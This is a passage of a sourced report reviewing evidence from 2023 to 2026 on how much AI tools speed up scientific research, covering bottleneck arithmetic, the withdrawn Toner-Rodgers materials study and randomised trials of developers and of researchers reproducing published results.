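# How much AI tools have sped up working scientists: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

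## What a speedup is, and how large it must be to compress decades into years

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools entered everyday scientific work after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Scientists now use them to search the literature, write code, analyse data, draft papers and design molecules. Since 2023, economists, computer scientists and AI companies have tried to measure how much faster research goes with these tools, and their figures differ widely. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published results for biomedical research and related desk work, and found claims ranging from less than twice as fast to about 300 times as fast. Much of that spread arises because people have timed different things and called them all a "speedup".

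### The tools and their users

Scientists use three broad kinds of AI tool. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, learns from text and code and answers requests in ordinary language. A specialised model does one scientific job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps, such as writing an analysis script, running it and fixing the errors, without a person directing each one. The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI's role in discovery, adds a category for systems that join AI to laboratory equipment.

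Scientists mostly use language models and specialised models for different work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined about 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data within a field.

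Scientists' use of AI has grown quickly. When the journal Nature (2023) polled its readers in the first months after ChatGPT appeared, about 80% of the 672 who answered had tried a chatbot, but only 8% used one every day. That October, roughly a third of postdocs in a global survey said they used AI to refine text, write code or organise the literature (Nordling, 2023, *How ChatGPT is transforming the postdoc experience*). In August 2025 the publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers and found that 84% used AI (*AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*), up from 57% a year earlier (Research Information, *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*). By September 2026 nearly half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed used some form of AI daily. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the rise in daily use from 8% to nearly half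 is only a rough guide.

Most of this use is still fairly ordinary. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The use of agents is newer. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Science. According to Mackenzie's *Early verdicts on Claude Science*, it packages an agent with the software that scientists use and can also suggest workflows for the laboratory bench. The date of a measurement therefore matters a good deal, because a figure from 2023 usually concerns a chatbot that helped with text and short pieces of code, while a figure from 2026 may concern an agent that completed a whole analysis.

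### What gets called a speedup

A speedup is how many times faster a particular piece of work gets done with AI than without it, so the number means little unless the work is specified.

In a hypothetical example, a plant biologist spends two years testing whether a certain gene helps wheat survive drought, and for much of that time she is waiting for wheat to grow. Once a quarter, she needs a script that measures leaves in photographs. Writing one used to take her ten hours and now takes two with a language model, so she does that task five times faster. But because she does it so rarely, she saves little more than half an hour a week on average.

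Suppose she also uses the model for email, reading and editing, and saves seven hours a week, about what Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported. In a 40-hour week, that is a speedup of roughly 1.2 on her working time. She spends the saved hours on more reading and on her students, and at the end of two years she publishes one paper, as she would have without the model.

She could instead spend the hours writing and publish her leaf-measuring method separately from the drought result, which would give her two papers from one project. Or she could study a second gene alongside the original one and finish two projects in the two years. Her throughput of projects would double, but each would take as long as before because the wheat grows no faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues ask researchers to report throughput and actual speed separately. Even two finished projects may not advance the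 field if five other groups with the same tools chose the same two genes.

The gain on her script is a *task speedup*. A *research speedup* applies to a whole project, from question to established result. Her project still takes two years, as it did before, so her research speedup is 1. *Compression of progress* would mean that wheat genetics as a field achieved in a few years what would have taken decades at its earlier pace.

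### The yardstick: a century in a decade

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and running as millions of copies. The 5-10 years begin only when such a system exists. In November 2026 he repeated the claim and said that so far "all we have are early results", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026).

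MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extended the idea to technology in general. They asked readers to imagine everything the world would develop by 2125 at the past century's rate arriving within ten years. Had the last century gone at that pace from 1925, people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. They consider this acceleration likely once AI can substitute for human researchers, though they expect it to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development or particle physics. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) also includes acceleration scenarios. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*.

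Doing a century of work in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, so ten is the benchmark for the measurements in this report. Smaller speedups are still valuable. With a 1.2-fold speedup, a field does ten years of work in a little over eight. With a twofold speedup, it does twenty years of work in ten, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far less than a century of work.

### The bottleneck formula

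A task speedup becomes a research speedup only in proportion to the time that the task used to take. Say a project lasts one unit of time without AI. AI makes a share *p* of that time *s* times faster and leaves the remainder alone. The accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the speedup of the whole is the old duration divided by the new one:

**research speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)**

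Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster, then *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, and the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − *p*). The bottleneck is the step that AI has not sped up and that limits the speed of the whole project.

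| Share of the time that AI speeds up (*p*) | That share 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold research speedup requires a ceiling of at least 10, so *p* has to be at least 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the accelerated work would have to take no time. At 0.95 it would have to go 19 times faster, and at 0.99, 11 times faster.

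Large speedups on small parts of a project therefore shorten it only slightly. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a project in which literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of the time. Doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, includes a similar calculation, in which a 20-fold speedup on a fifth of the work gives an overall speedup of 1.235 times.

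The share *p* refers to calendar time. A month of waiting for wheat to grow takes few of the biologist's working hours, but it still counts as a month of the project. Hebenstreit and colleagues apply this to an imaginary 36-month biomedical project, with 24 months of cognitive work (such as reading, planning, analysis and writing) and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. Doubling the speed of the cognitive work gives a research speedup of 1.5, and doubling the speed of the compressible laboratory work as well raises it to 1.8. If cognitive work goes 100 times faster and the laboratory work is unchanged, the project goes about three times faster. A tenfold speedup also requires the compressible laboratory work to go 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, 83% of which is the three months of waiting.

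They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects those researchers had led. On average, cognitive work had taken 73% of the time. With that share, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 3.7 times, even if AI did all the thinking and writing instantly. The real ceiling may well be lower, since the 73% includes the publication process, and writing faster doesn't shorten the wait for reviewers. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round.

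The share of scientific work that AI can speed up varies by field. It is larger where researchers can check results without a laboratory, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect the formal and theoretical disciplines to gain more at first.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula holds only if the project keeps the same steps in the same order, nobody moves effort between steps, and scientists keep asking the same questions. In practice all of these conditions fail to some degree, so the true speedup can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

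The overall speedup can be higher if steps overlap. A team that checks early candidates while still generating later ones finishes sooner with the same total work. AI can also reduce the amount of slow work needed without making that work faster. If the wheat biologist used a specialised model to choose which three of twenty gene variants to trial, she might grow one generation of plants instead of several. Amodei expects a good deal of this in the long run, for example cell experiments that replace slower work on live animals.

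The research speedup can be lower because faster steps create more work for slower ones. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent substantial time verifying AI output. If checking the AI's output adds a tenth of the original duration to the half-and-half project above, the research speedup drops from 1.8 to about 1.5.

Moving effort has its largest consequences at the scale of a field. Running ten times as many projects in parallel could in principle make a field progress ten times faster without shortening any single project, so the 0.9 threshold applies to the duration of a project and does not strictly limit a field. Amodei relies on this possibility, arguing that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another and that scientists could therefore pursue them in parallel. But Epoch AI's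 *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only to the extent that the work divides into different useful tasks whose results can be combined. Amodei himself is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Speedup is harder to measure when AI changes which questions scientists study. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of a shift toward safer questions, which could increase the number of finished projects while each contributes less. But scientists also sometimes use AI to attempt something that nobody would have tried without it, which leaves no earlier duration from which to calculate a speedup.

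### How anyone can know

A speedup is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, and nobody can observe both times for the same piece of work. Once a biologist has written a script with AI, she can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Researchers instead use a comparison group of people who do comparable work without the tool, and the result depends heavily on which group they choose. One of the largest figures in Hebenstreit and colleagues' review, 75 to 300 times faster, compares the eight minutes an AI system took to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors say such an article takes them. Nobody timed the system and the editors on the same articles.

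The best comparison comes from a randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the AI tool and who works without it. With enough participants, the groups will be about equally skilled, equally keen on AI, and similar even in ways nobody recorded, so a clear difference in speed can be attributed to the tool. But few scientists will agree to go without a useful tool throughout a two-year project, so randomised experiments mostly measure task speedups.

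Without randomisation, comparisons suffer from selection effects, which are differences between users and non-users that existed before anyone used AI. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 10,400 researchers by Springer Nature and Chinese partners. About 48% of early-career researchers often used AI to gather information or to improve and edit papers, against about 34% of more senior ones. Anyone who compares the papers of AI users with those of non-users is therefore partly comparing younger scientists with older ones. Comparing the same person before and after adoption removes that difference, but a scientist may well take up AI just when she has many results to write up.

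The remaining difficulty is relying on self-reports. OpenAI's researchers asked 251 of the scientists in their study about the effects of AI. According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, the respondents thought that they completed research tasks almost twice as fast with AI and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people judge their own productivity badly and that AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse. Perceived and measured speed can differ widely. The respondents had also signed up for a ChatGPT research plan, so the sample is subject to selection bias as well.

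| Kind of evidence | What it usually measures | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments | Time or quality on a set task | People assigned by lot to work without AI | Short tasks, often few participants |
| Publication records | Papers per researcher | Apparent non-users, or the same people earlier | Selection effects; a paper is not a discovery |
| Surveys | Hours saved, felt speed | One that the respondent imagines | Self-report; keen users are likelier to answer |
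| Usage logs | What scientists ask for, and how often | Usually none | Record of use, with no record of results |
| Case reports | Duration of one project | An estimate of the usual time | Developers tend to publish successes |

These weaknesses bias estimates in different directions. Self-report and hand-picked cases tend to overstate the speedup. A randomised experiment can understate it if the participants have had little practice with the tool, or if developers have replaced the tool with a much better one by the time the results appear. Selection effects can bias an estimate either way, because a scientist who is falling behind has as much reason to try AI as one who is doing well.

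## The withdrawn study of AI in a materials laboratory

In late 2024 one study seemed to have avoided most of these weaknesses. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more new materials. Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where two prominent economists praised his work. The paper was a preprint that no journal had published. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in his data or findings.

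### The claimed experiment

As Toner-Rodgers described it, scientists entered the properties they wanted in a material, such as how strongly it should bend light, and the tool's neural networks, trained on known materials, proposed structures that might have them. Many of the proposed structures would be unstable or useless, so scientists still had to choose which to make and test.

The company supposedly began the rollout in May 2022. It divided 221 research teams by lot into three waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists, about six months apart. In a staggered rollout of this kind, the teams that are still waiting serve as the comparison group until their own turn comes. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have records from May 2020 to June 2024, which would have given him two years of data from before the rollout. His basic equation was:

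**y(i, t) = α(i) + ω(t) + δ · D(i, t − l) + ε(i, t)**

Here *y* is the output of team *i* in month *t*. The term α accounts for lasting differences in productivity between teams, and ω accounts for anything that affects all teams in the same month, such as a budget cut. *D* is 1 if the team already had the tool *l* months earlier and 0 otherwise. The effect of the tool is δ, and ε is noise.

Toner-Rodgers reported that by the last five months of the records, the tool had raised discoveries of materials by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. A "discovery" was a compound added to the laboratory's database of materials fit for use in products. Scientists had averaged a little over 0.4 discoveries a year before the rollout, so the claimed gain comes to about one extra material per scientist every five years.

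Toner-Rodgers claimed that the tool mostly helped the scientists who were already the best, raising output by 81% in the top tenth and hardly at all in the bottom third. In his account, the tool automated 57% of idea generation, which left scientists to judge its suggestions. Those with good judgement picked the promising candidates, and the others wasted time testing bad ones. He also reported a survey with 447 responses, in which 82% of scientists said they were less satisfied with their work because it had become less creative and made less use of their skills.

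If the data had been real, this would have been unusually strong evidence. A staggered rollout avoids the usual obstacle to long randomised experiments, because nobody has to give up a useful tool and some people just get it later. The main outcomes were counts of materials, patents and prototypes rather than scientists' impressions of their own speed. Toner-Rodgers also claimed to have tracked the discoveries through later stages, where the gain fell from 44% more materials to 17% more prototypes, and to 13–15% more prototypes per dollar spent. He offered a bottleneck in prototyping as one possible reason. Even at face value, the largest average gain was a 1.44-fold increase in throughput at one stage of research, far less than a tenfold increase.

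The design would still have had a weakness. On the stated schedule, every team had the tool by about May 2023. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the effect on prototypes took more than a year to appear, and by then every team had the tool. That result would have depended on comparing teams that had used it for longer with teams that had used it for less time, which is weaker than a comparison with teams that had never had it.

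### From praise to disavowal

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, reports that Toner-Rodgers told friends near the end of his first semester, in 2023, that an old classmate at a large materials company might be able to get him data from an AI experiment. The next semester he pitched the idea to David Autor, a leading labour economist. On June 4, 2024, he presented early results to about two dozen students and professors, including Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year.

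The findings did not support either man's views. Autor thinks AI could narrow income gaps by letting more people do expert work, but Toner-Rodgers reported that the best scientists had pulled further ahead. Acemoglu doubts that AI makes workers much more productive, but the paper reported a large productivity gain. Dugan and Lahart suggest that these mixed findings resembled the messiness of real life, which may have made the paper easier to believe. Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a May 2025 blog post by a writer with a background in materials science.

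The paper spread quickly. In November 2024, Toner-Rodgers presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, testimony to Congress cited it, and the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution posted its abstract in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). Nature covered the paper on December 3 in *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024), and the Wall Street Journal profiled Toner-Rodgers later that month. He had also submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the field's most prestigious journals, and his website said that the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it. If so, referees had probably read the manuscript, but the journal had not accepted it.

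On January 5, 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor with questions about the paper's "academic integrity". The two professors began to investigate, and in February they took the case to MIT's committee on discipline. The committee's review was confidential, so people outside it had no reason to stop using the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a Materials Research Society workshop on March 5. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official publications that referred to the paper after the review began, one from the US Congressional Research Service on March 27 and one from the European Central Bank on April 1.

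On May 16, 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It did not disclose what the review had found, citing student privacy law and its own policies, but said the author was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor added a joint statement asking people not to rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion. They said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

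The paper was posted on arXiv, a public preprint repository where normally only an author can request a withdrawal. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to make that request, and when he had not done so, the university wrote to arXiv itself. arXiv then removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note now attached to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the study. MIT also contacted the Quarterly Journal of Economics, which had never published the paper and so had nothing to retract.

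### The warning signs

Many of the published criticisms concern plausibility. The company supposedly had more than 1,000 people working mainly on discovering materials, spread across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. The BS Detector could identify only four American companies that might fit, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and none fitted well. It was also odd that a company would run a large randomised trial on its own staff and hand the results to a single first-year student. Elkan wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would not boast about it, and he thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date of deployment. All of this is inference from how companies usually behave, and a real company could have had private reasons for secrecy. The inference became stronger when Corning and 3M told the Wall Street Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor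 shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Dugan and Lahart report no such denial from DuPont or Dow.

The results were also suspiciously tidy. Materials, patents and prototypes all increased, as did quality and novelty, and nearly every effect was statistically significant. Even a round of layoffs fitted the argument. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company had dismissed 3% of its researchers in the final month, and that those in the bottom quarter for judgement had nearly a 10% chance of losing their jobs, compared with less than 2% for everyone else. Field data from 221 teams would normally include a few results that didn't fit. Tidiness alone proves little, however, because a powerful tool tested on a large sample could improve many measures at once.

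The materials science looked wrong to people who knew the subject. Toner-Rodgers measured quality by the distance between the properties scientists had aimed for and the properties they got. The BS Detector objected that laboratories often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to a single target number. To measure novelty, Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the atomic structure of each new crystal with more than 150,000 known materials. That is difficult even for specialists, and he gave few details of how he had done it. The blogger also argued that one similarity scale makes no sense across such different classes of material. Toner-Rodgers restricted the measure to crystals, which weakens this objection, but alloys and ceramics would still be hard to put on one scale. The blogger added that the plotted distribution looked eerily like one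 from an earlier paper on drugs, which is suggestive but does not prove copying.

Anyone with the preprint can check other problems by arithmetic. An estimate is usually significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error, and at the 1% level if it is at least about 2.6 times. In his table on quality, Toner-Rodgers marked an estimate of 0.066 with a standard error of 0.032 as significant at 1%, although the ratio is only 2.1. He marked another, 0.0014 with a standard error of 0.008, as significant at 5%, although the ratio is below 0.2. Even if he misplaced a decimal point and meant 0.014, the ratio would be 1.75, which is still too small.

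The table that breaks down the tool's effect by skill contains a more serious discrepancy. Toner-Rodgers scaled the skill scores so that the average scientist scores zero, and the tool's estimated effect for that scientist is 0.0015. He reads 0.148 in the same table as 14.8 percentage points, so the average scientist gained 0.15 percentage points, which is very hard to reconcile with the headline gain of 44%. Honest papers contain mistakes too, so these errors do not establish fabrication, but they are reason enough to distrust the results.

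Dugan and Lahart compared drafts of the paper and found that the number of teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September, while the share of idea generation done by AI went from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. A stricter inclusion rule might explain the first change, but the two together should have prompted questions. On January 31, 2025, Corning filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, over the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it, and Corning won control of it. He may have wanted it to fake correspondence with the company, but nobody has shown publicly how he used it.

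Toner-Rodgers gave other students a different account in a WhatsApp message in May 2025. He said he had obtained real data from a materials company, then faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study, and the company denials make that explanation more likely. MIT's public statement does not settle the question. The answer hardly matters for measuring AI's effect, because even by his own account the paper rests on data that no outsider can check and an agreement that he forged.

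### What the withdrawal changes

The paper's numbers can't be used as evidence for either side. That rules out the 44% figure favoured by optimists, as well as findings favoured by people who worry about AI, including that scientists were unhappy and that the bottom third gained almost nothing. Toner-Rodgers had also contrasted his results with earlier studies of language models, in which AI had not widened the gap between stronger and weaker workers, and that contrast can't be relied on either.

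The withdrawal also does not show that AI failed to help materials scientists. A failed experiment would have been evidence against the tool, but there is no reliable evidence that this experiment took place. Readers who raised their estimate of AI's effect because of the paper should return to their earlier estimate, but they have no reason to go below it.

A paper can keep circulating after it is removed from a repository. On December 25, 2025, seven months after MIT's statement, the entry for Toner-Rodgers in EconPapers, a widely used index of economics research, still had no warning and showed the original abstract, which described a randomised trial with a 44% gain. The figure can also reach later reviews and forecasts through work that cited the preprint in good faith, so it is worth checking whether an estimate of AI's effect on research depends on it.

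The case also showed a limit to ranking evidence by study design. Randomisation removes selection effects only if it actually took place, and readers of this paper could not check that because the company was anonymous and the data were private. Economists could judge the statistics but not the chemistry, and a computer scientist raised the questions that prompted the investigation. MIT's economics professors have since discussed looking at the raw data behind graduate students' papers. A replacement study would need a similar rollout over a similar period, at a laboratory willing to confirm that the rollout happened and to let outsiders examine the records.

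## Randomised experiments

Most of the remaining randomised trials are smaller or shorter than the rollout Toner-Rodgers described. Many of them tested software developers, which is relevant because scientists also write a lot of code. In other trials, which were closer to research itself, people re-ran the analyses behind published papers, worked at a laboratory bench or received AI comments on their manuscripts.

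Researchers usually report the results as a percentage change in time, which is easy to misread. If *S* is the change in how long a task takes when people may use AI, then:

**task speedup = 1 / (1 + *S*)**

A task that takes 20% less time has *S* = −0.2 and a speedup of 1.25. One that takes 20% more time has a speedup of 0.83.

### Timing programmers

In an early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a basic web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time than those without it, a task speedup of about 2.3. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles code the model was trained on.

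Field experiments in real workplaces avoid that problem, but they tend to measure output instead of time. Cui and colleagues ran three of them with 4,867 professional developers and found that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can mislead, because a developer with AI may split the same work into more pieces or write longer code that does the same thing. Alimena (2026) adds in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* that professional developers are not necessarily representative of people who write code for particle physics.

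Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, designed their own trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were already listed, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one up afterwards. Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

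Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The difference in raw averages was larger, at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty. Because the interval nearly reaches zero, the trial is stronger evidence against a large speedup than for a large slowdown.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept. The projects were also difficult for the tools of the time, averaging more than a million lines of code and following conventions familiar only to the developers. Becker and colleagues treat these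 explanations as suggestive, because 16 developers are too few to test them separately.

This result is now dated, since it describes tools from early 2025. It also comes from people who knew their code extremely well and had little to learn from an assistant. A wheat biologist who needs a leaf-measuring script once a quarter is in nearly the opposite position. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

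### Felt speed and measured speed

The finding that developers overestimated AI's benefit has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom Becker and colleagues asked were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

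The developers were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

The trial relied partly on self-report, because the developers logged their own hours, though the researchers could compare many of the logs with screen recordings. Recording how long a task took is also much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. Most surveys of scientists rely on such guesses. Dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would be wrong, since that figure comes from one group in one setting. But the trial does show that skilled people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

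### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that these returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

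The main problem was that a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. They tended to expect the most from AI, so if they were right, the experiment missed the largest speedups and its estimate is too low.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that they guessed would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Leaving out such tasks also makes the estimate too low.

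Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it was, so the result again understates the speedup.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably strengthened the same selection, because someone who loses a lot of time without AI needs more money to agree to work without it. The cut also makes the two experiments harder to compare, because fewer people would have wanted to take part at the lower rate even if the tools had stayed the same. However, METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason fewer people wanted to take part.

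The difficulty of timing agents could bias the result in either direction. By late 2025, developers often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. A developer who logs all the time until the agent finishes makes AI look slower than it was, because she got other work done in the meantime. If she logs only the time she spent paying attention, she is measuring saved labour, and the task may not have finished any sooner. Differences in the work itself are just as hard to interpret. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Others said they had moved towards tasks that suited AI, so the time they saved may overstate the value they gained.

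METR judged that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It has since considered shorter and more intensive experiments, tasks set by the researchers, and assigning some people to do all their work without AI, rather than only certain tasks. Each option has drawbacks. Tasks set by researchers are less realistic, for example, and even fewer people would agree to give up AI for everything. Similar experiments with scientists would face the same problems.

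### Researchers writing and checking code

Scientists have to defend the code behind their results, so it matters whether they understand code written largely by AI. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 47 students, 14 professional developers and 8 software-engineering researchers. In a crossover design, each person did one task with AI and a different one without it, in random order. The researchers and professionals wrote a program to manage a list of gift ideas and added features to the video game Snake, with up to 75 minutes for each task.

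The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI as without it. There was no strong evidence that AI changed the time participants took, but this is hard to interpret because everyone who ran out of time was recorded at the 75-minute limit. Participants then answered technical questions about the code they had produced, and the median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. Only eight of the 69 participants were researchers, too few to show whether the pattern holds for them, and the tasks (a gift list and Snake) have little in common with a scientific analysis.

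Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, studied a task much closer to research. Between February and November 2024 they assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper using the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI. Others could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as much as they liked. A third group had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, the data or the code.

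| | Without AI | With ChatGPT as assistant | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The differences in success and speed between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. But the teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also matters more, because major errors could have affected a paper's conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues note that people may have tried harder when they had no AI to share the responsibility, but the same could happen in real research.

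In this trial too, participants' impressions of speed differed from the measurements. In focus groups held in April 2025, members of the AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped things up, although they already knew that the trial had found no such gain.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a small trial. The trial used one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five people made 50 attempts in total to reproduce these results, half by hand and half with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex (p = 0.002). The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with Codex did.

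In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The speedup of 2.11 therefore mostly compares a person's working time with an agent's running time. Someone who did other things while the agent ran would have cut their own working time by more than a factor of 2.11.

Two years of progress in AI must explain some of the difference between the two trials, since an agent can install software, run code and fix errors, while a 2024 chatbot left much of that to its user. The work was also different. Brodeur and colleagues had chosen results that they could reproduce with minimal adjustments, such as correcting the location of a file, so there was little tedious work for AI to remove. Participants in the later trial said the agent was most useful for tedious work, especially setting up the software that each paper needed.

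In both trials the participants were co-authors of the paper and knew whether they were using AI, so their hopes for the result could have influenced how they worked. The later trial was also much smaller, and its five participants, though experienced in reproducing papers, cannot represent researchers in general. Nadgir and colleagues also had no independently verified answers to check the results against, so they could measure how quickly a session ended but not how often it reached the correct answer. This is a significant gap given the errors missed in 2024.

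Even if the speedup is taken at face value, it applies to reproducing a published result, which is only a small part of research. If computing took up half of a project's time and all of it went 2.11 times faster, the whole project would go about 1.4 times faster.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

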